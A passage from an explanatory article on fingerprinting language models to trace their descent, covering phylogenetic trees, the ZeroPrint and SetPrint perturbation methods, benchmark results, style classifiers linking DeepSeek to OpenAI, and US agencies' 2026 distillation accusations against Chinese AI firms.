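The closest pair is A and C, which have different parents. Neighbour joining, the method Yax and colleagues borrowed from genetics, avoids this mistake by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. For $n$ models, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

$$(n-2)\,d_{ij}-R_i-R_j,$$

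where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s distances to all the others. Here $R$ is 1.4 for A and C and 2.0 for B and D. The value is −2.4 for A and B, and also for C and D, but −2.2 for every other pair, so the method finds the true siblings. It then replaces the joined pair with a single point, recalculates the distances and repeats the process until the tree is complete.

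The biological analogy is imperfect because common ancestors of living species are usually extinct, while the parents of language models are often still in use. Mistral 7B is the parent of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, yet neighbour joining places all three at the tips of branches, as if they were siblings. The distance between two models is also the same in both directions. A tree can therefore show that two models are close, but not which came first.

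### What PhyloLM recovered

Yax and colleagues first tried PhyloLM on a branch of the Mistral family whose developers had documented how their models were related. With math prompts, the method reconstructed the true tree exactly from the five most recent models. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

They then built larger trees from 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, and the Llama group divided further by version and size. Among the closed chat models, Google's PaLM and Gemini shared a branch, while Claude had its own. The chat results are less reliable because chat services add hidden text to the prompt, so the models aren't all continuing the same "gene".

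Falcon, OPT, Pythia and some GPT-3 models were mixed together in the family tree, although none of these families descends from another. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Models that share training data can evidently end up close together even if they share no weights.

PhyloLM's distances also help predict test scores. Yax and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates a model's score from its similarity to other models. They left out one family at a time and predicted its members' scores. Across six standard tests, the predicted and true scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the predictions explained about half of the variation. The method uses about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU, so it could give a first estimate of a new model's ability with less computation.

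The predictions worked on families that the formula had never seen, so the distances must partly reflect how capable a model is. This complicates tracing descent, since two unrelated models may look closer than they should if they are about equally good at mathematics or code.

### Right neighbours, wrong clusters

In July 2026, Bruckner built a tree of 165 models from their one-word answers, using Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distance. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when Bruckner cut the tree into 19 clusters, the same as the number of family labels, the clusters hardly matched the families. Their adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters and families agree on which pairs of models belong together, was 0.023. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters.

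Both results can hold because a nearest neighbour is a single model, while a cluster must contain a whole family and exclude all other models. For example, two developers might each have two old models and two new ones. If each model most resembles the other model of the same age from its own developer, the nearest neighbour identifies the right developer in all eight cases. But if the old models of both developers also resemble one another more than they resemble the new ones, cutting the tree in two separates old from new. Each cluster then contains half of each family, and the adjusted Rand index is −0.17, worse than random.

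The labels lower the index further. Seventeen of Bruckner's models are labelled "other" and come from unrelated vendors, so there is no reason to expect them to cluster. Without them, the nearest neighbour is right about two times in three. Bruckner also used average linkage, which may have added to the mismatch. It joins the groups that are closest on average and doesn't correct for models that have changed unusually much, so in the example with models A to D, it would join A to C first.

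The nearest neighbour is also much better evidence for some families than for others.

| Family | Models | Share of models matched to this family that belong to it | Share of its members matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 12 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama | 12 | 88% | 58% |
| Mistral | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| GPT | 21 | 70% | 90% |
| Claude | 12 | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen | 30 | 50% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 46% | 75% |
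| Gemini | 11 | 43% | 55% |

When a model's nearest neighbour is a Qwen model, it belongs to the Qwen family only about half the time. The true figure may be higher, because Bruckner took the labels from developers' documentation. If a vendor built a model on Qwen without disclosing it, a correct match would be counted as an error.

### Palmyra, Cogito and Nemotron

Three of Bruckner's models show how much a short distance can mean, and how little.

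| Comparison | Distance | Documented relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 (median) | Same model |
| One model at two hosts | 0.227 (median) | Same model |
| Two different models | 0.463 (median) | Mostly unrelated |
| Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B | 0.141 | None disclosed |
| Cogito v2.1 and three DeepSeek models | 0.268–0.308 | Cogito has a DeepSeek base |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super and Qwen models | 0.303 | Nemotron has a Llama base |

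The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Its answers are closer to those of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B than a single model's answers typically are when two different hosts serve it. Bruckner calls the two models indistinguishable, which may go slightly too far. The halves of one model's answers were smaller samples than the full sets, and smaller samples differ more by chance, so two identical models would probably have scored a little below 0.14.

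Parikh found the same pair with different questions. Qwen3 235B was Palmyra X5's nearest neighbour by 2.3 nats per question, which makes an average answer about ten times as likely under Qwen's profile as under the next candidate's, and Palmyra X5 was Qwen3 235B's nearest neighbour in turn. Parikh cautions that the two models answering alike doesn't show that one derives from the other. He also notes that OpenRouter billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question to Palmyra X5, so hidden text may affect its answers. But a hidden prompt usually moves a model away from its own profile, and is unlikely to have moved Palmyra's so close to Qwen's by chance.

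A Qwen base is the simplest explanation. Writer has built on another company's model at least once. Its report on X5's successor, Palmyra x6, lists GLM-5.2 as the base. Writer could settle the question by disclosing how it trained X5 or by letting someone compare the weights.

The tree matches the documentation for Cogito v2.1. Deep Cogito trained it from DeepSeek's V3 base model, and its three nearest neighbours are all DeepSeek models. Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 has a documented Llama base but is closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the traces of a model's origin.

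Cogito is about as far from DeepSeek, its documented base, as Nemotron is from Qwen, which is not its documented base. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from a distance of 0.3 alone whether one model was built on the other. A very short distance, such as Palmyra's, is much stronger evidence of descent, but a long one doesn't rule it out.

### Changing the prompt and comparing the replies

Because further training changes a model's answers, two methods look instead at how the answers change with the prompt. Shao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this in their work on ZeroPrint. A neural network passes numbers through functions that flatten some differences, so much of the information about its weights is lost from its outputs. In a single unit that computes $Y=f(WX+K)$ from an input $X$, the output changes with the input at the rate $Wf'(WX+K)$. This rate has the weight $W$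 as a direct factor, whereas the output depends on $W$ only through $f$.

Shao and colleagues considered the simple case of one unit with normally distributed inputs. Using an approximation, they proved that observing the rate of change gives more than four times as much information about the weight as observing the output. This is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how much information survives in the text of a model with billions of weights.

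ZeroPrint estimates the rate of change from text alone.

1. The investigator takes two unfinished pieces of code and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones.
2. The investigator sends each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, which gives 200 replies.
3. An embedding model turns every prompt and reply into 768 numbers, and ZeroPrint averages the replies to each prompt.
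4. For each piece of code, ZeroPrint finds a matrix $J$ that predicts the change in the replies from the change in the prompt, $\Delta y\approx J\,\Delta x$. The average of the two matrices is the model's fingerprint.
5. ZeroPrint computes the correlation between the fingerprints of the two models and treats a high value as evidence of descent.

Each matrix has about 590,000 entries, and ZeroPrint estimates it from only four changes, so the estimate is rough. Increasing the number of variants to 14 per piece of code raised the AUC from 0.720 to 0.778, but required 600 replies instead of 200. Repeating each prompt also helps, as the AUC was only 0.607 with a single reply per prompt.

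In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) dispense with the matrix. They introduce typing errors into four pieces of code by swapping neighbouring letters in five words, and make four such variants of each. For every variant they calculate how the average reply moved, as an embedding, and scale the change to length 1. If $r_i$ is the source model's change for variant $i$ and $t_i$ the suspect's, the score is

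$$\tau=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(t_i-\bar t),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar t$ are each model's average change and $K$ is the number of variants, here 16. Subtracting the averages removes whatever a model does in response to any typing error, such as remarking that the code looks garbled.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and two errors changed the source model's replies by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the suspect's replies change in the same way, $\tau$ is 0.2. If the suspect's replies change by the same amounts but with the two errors swapped, $\tau$ is −0.2. In the swapped case, a plain average of the similarities between the two models' changes for the same error would still be 0.6, which would make the suspect look like a relative.

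### How well tests of descent work

Both methods have been tested on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 model instances built from seven small base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Some instances were trained further or merged from several models, and others run with a different system prompt or added documents. The task is to decide whether a given instance derives from a given source model.

| Method | What it needs | AUC | Descendants caught at 1% false positives |
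|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | The models' internal states | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA with a classifier | Replies and labelled examples | 0.806 | 29% |
| SetPrint | Replies | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Replies | 0.720 | 37% |
| MMD test | Replies | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Replies and a trained network | 0.632 | 25% |

When Han and colleagues ran ZeroPrint themselves, it caught 32% of descendants instead of 37%. SetPrint did better on every measure with the same number of replies, but it still missed three descendants in five at the strict threshold. If five of 100 suspected models descended from a developer's model, SetPrint would on average find two of them and wrongly flag about one of the other 95. It is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but much too weak to support a copyright claim. If the suspected model's weights are public, comparing them directly with those of the developer's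 model is far more reliable.

Checks by Han and colleagues suggest that the typing errors matter less than the method's premise implies. They shuffled the suspect's changes so that each was no longer paired with the same error in the source model. Shuffling across all the pieces of code lowered the AUC to 0.494, no better than chance, but shuffling only among the four variants of the same code lowered it from 0.776 to 0.746. Most of the evidence therefore comes from which piece of code the model was completing. One likely reason is that all four changes for a piece of code are measured from the same average reply, so any oddity in that reply affects all of them. The response to each error still adds some evidence, especially at the strict threshold, where the catch rate fell from 40% to 34%.

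LeaFBench includes distilled models, but these overall scores combine results for every kind of change, so they don't show how well either method would detect distillation alone, where the copy may share no weights with the original.

### Can outputs show that one model learned from another?

Distillation, or training one model on text from another, leaves traces that can replace much of the trained model's own fingerprint. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, two unrelated models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

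The experiment, in which the teacher was already known, shows that a shared teacher makes two students alike. It doesn't show that an investigator could identify an unknown teacher from one student. To test that, researchers could train copies of one base model on the replies of different teachers, and one copy on human writing. They would then check whether a classifier that had never seen any of the copies matched each to its teacher. The copy trained on human writing would be essential, because it would show how often the classifier would attribute a model to a teacher when there was none.

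The best-known attempt to identify a model's teacher from its style concerns DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers with different designs and training data. The three researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Their system names a source only when all three classifiers agree. It could recognize four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models.

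According to Tech.co's *Study*, the system assigned 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4. Copyleaks reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

The contrast with Phi-4 shows that the system doesn't assign every unfamiliar model to OpenAI. But a developer who never used OpenAI's outputs might still produce a model that writes like OpenAI's. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how often that would happen, because it counts texts that the system attributed to the wrong family. R1 is one model, however many texts it generated, and a single contrasting model isn't enough to establish how often independent developers would produce such a model.

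The classifiers also had no DeepSeek category, and other classifiers that lacked a category for the model being tested have produced similar matches. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which had no Grok category, attributed most of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, and Ko and colleagues' ATLAS did much the same with newer Grok and DeepSeek models. These results don't show whether all of these models learned from OpenAI's outputs or whether GPT's style is close to what many chatbots have in common.

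In *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found DeepSeek's output most similar to that of Gemini and Claude, not GPT. Which model appears most similar can depend on the texts and the measure of similarity, so a finding from one classifier needs confirmation from another kind of test. Shai Nisan of Copyleaks told Windows Central that the similarity does not definitively prove that DeepSeek's model is a derivative.

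### Other reasons for a resemblance

Shared web data is the most general alternative explanation for similarity between models. PhyloLM grouped OPT with Pythia because both had trained on Common Crawl. The web now also contains a great deal of text by ChatGPT and other chatbots, so a developer who trains on web pages trains on other models' outputs without querying those models.

Two models can also resemble each other because both descend from a third. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same Llama model will produce similar models, although neither copied the other. If the common parent isn't among the models being compared, the two descendants may be each other's nearest neighbours.

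Similar post-training can make models resemble each other even when they have different bases. Several developers may use the same public collection of chatbot conversations. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the shared dialogues alone made two unrelated models look alike. An observer could easily conclude that one had learned from the other.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often these innocent causes produce a resemblance, so it can't be calculated without an estimate of that rate. Suppose that half of a group of suspected models learned from OpenAI's outputs and that 90% of those write like OpenAI's models. If 60% of the others also do, for innocent reasons, then finding that a model writes like OpenAI's raises the probability that it learned from OpenAI's outputs only from 50% to 60%. If just 5% of the others did, the probability would rise to 95%.

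A lack of resemblance isn't strong evidence against copying either. A developer might take only solved mathematics problems or working code from another model, which carry little of its conversational style. Later post-training could also hide the resemblance, as it seems to have done with Nemotron and its Llama base.

### What the US agencies' accusations rest on

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

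The agencies describe how the companies got access, but not how the companies' models write. According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through official APIs, cloud providers and aggregators, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, but do not compare outputs.

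The agencies don't explain how they know this. Token volumes, shared subscriptions and switching between access routes could come from account records or intelligence, but nobody could infer them from a finished model's replies. The accusation therefore appears to rest on records of access. The agencies' advice to American companies fits this reading, because it focuses on unusual accounts, prompts and patterns of use.

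Anthropic had described its own evidence in similar terms in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, and the White House followed in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

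Such records can show whether a company obtained another model's replies, which outputs alone can't. None of the innocent causes of resemblance would create thousands of fraudulent accounts. But the accuser has to link those accounts to the right company, and records of requests don't show what the company did with the replies. Companies also use rival models for ordinary work. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write software for internal use, which would generate a lot of traffic without training a model. The records aren't public, so outsiders have to rely on the agencies and on companies that compete with the accused.

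The agencies' advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither can have contributed to the early 2025 version of R1. The agencies may be counting later versions of R1 and V3, or the dates may be wrong, but the list can't explain why Copyleaks found a resemblance to OpenAI in March 2025.

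The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This could interfere with audits of resellers. If a developer alters the replies it sends through a transfer station, the genuine model could fail a customer's comparison with the official API.

Fingerprints could test at least one of the agencies' specific claims. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If both claims are right, and if the data affected the models' style, K3 should resemble Claude more than K2 does. Anyone with access to the four models could check this, and could account for changes in web text by looking for the same shift in other developers' models over the same period. A clear shift only in Kimi would be hard to attribute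 to shared web data, though a new public training collection could still explain it. Finding no shift would be weak evidence against the claims, because the agencies allege that Moonshot mainly wanted skills such as mathematics and software engineering.
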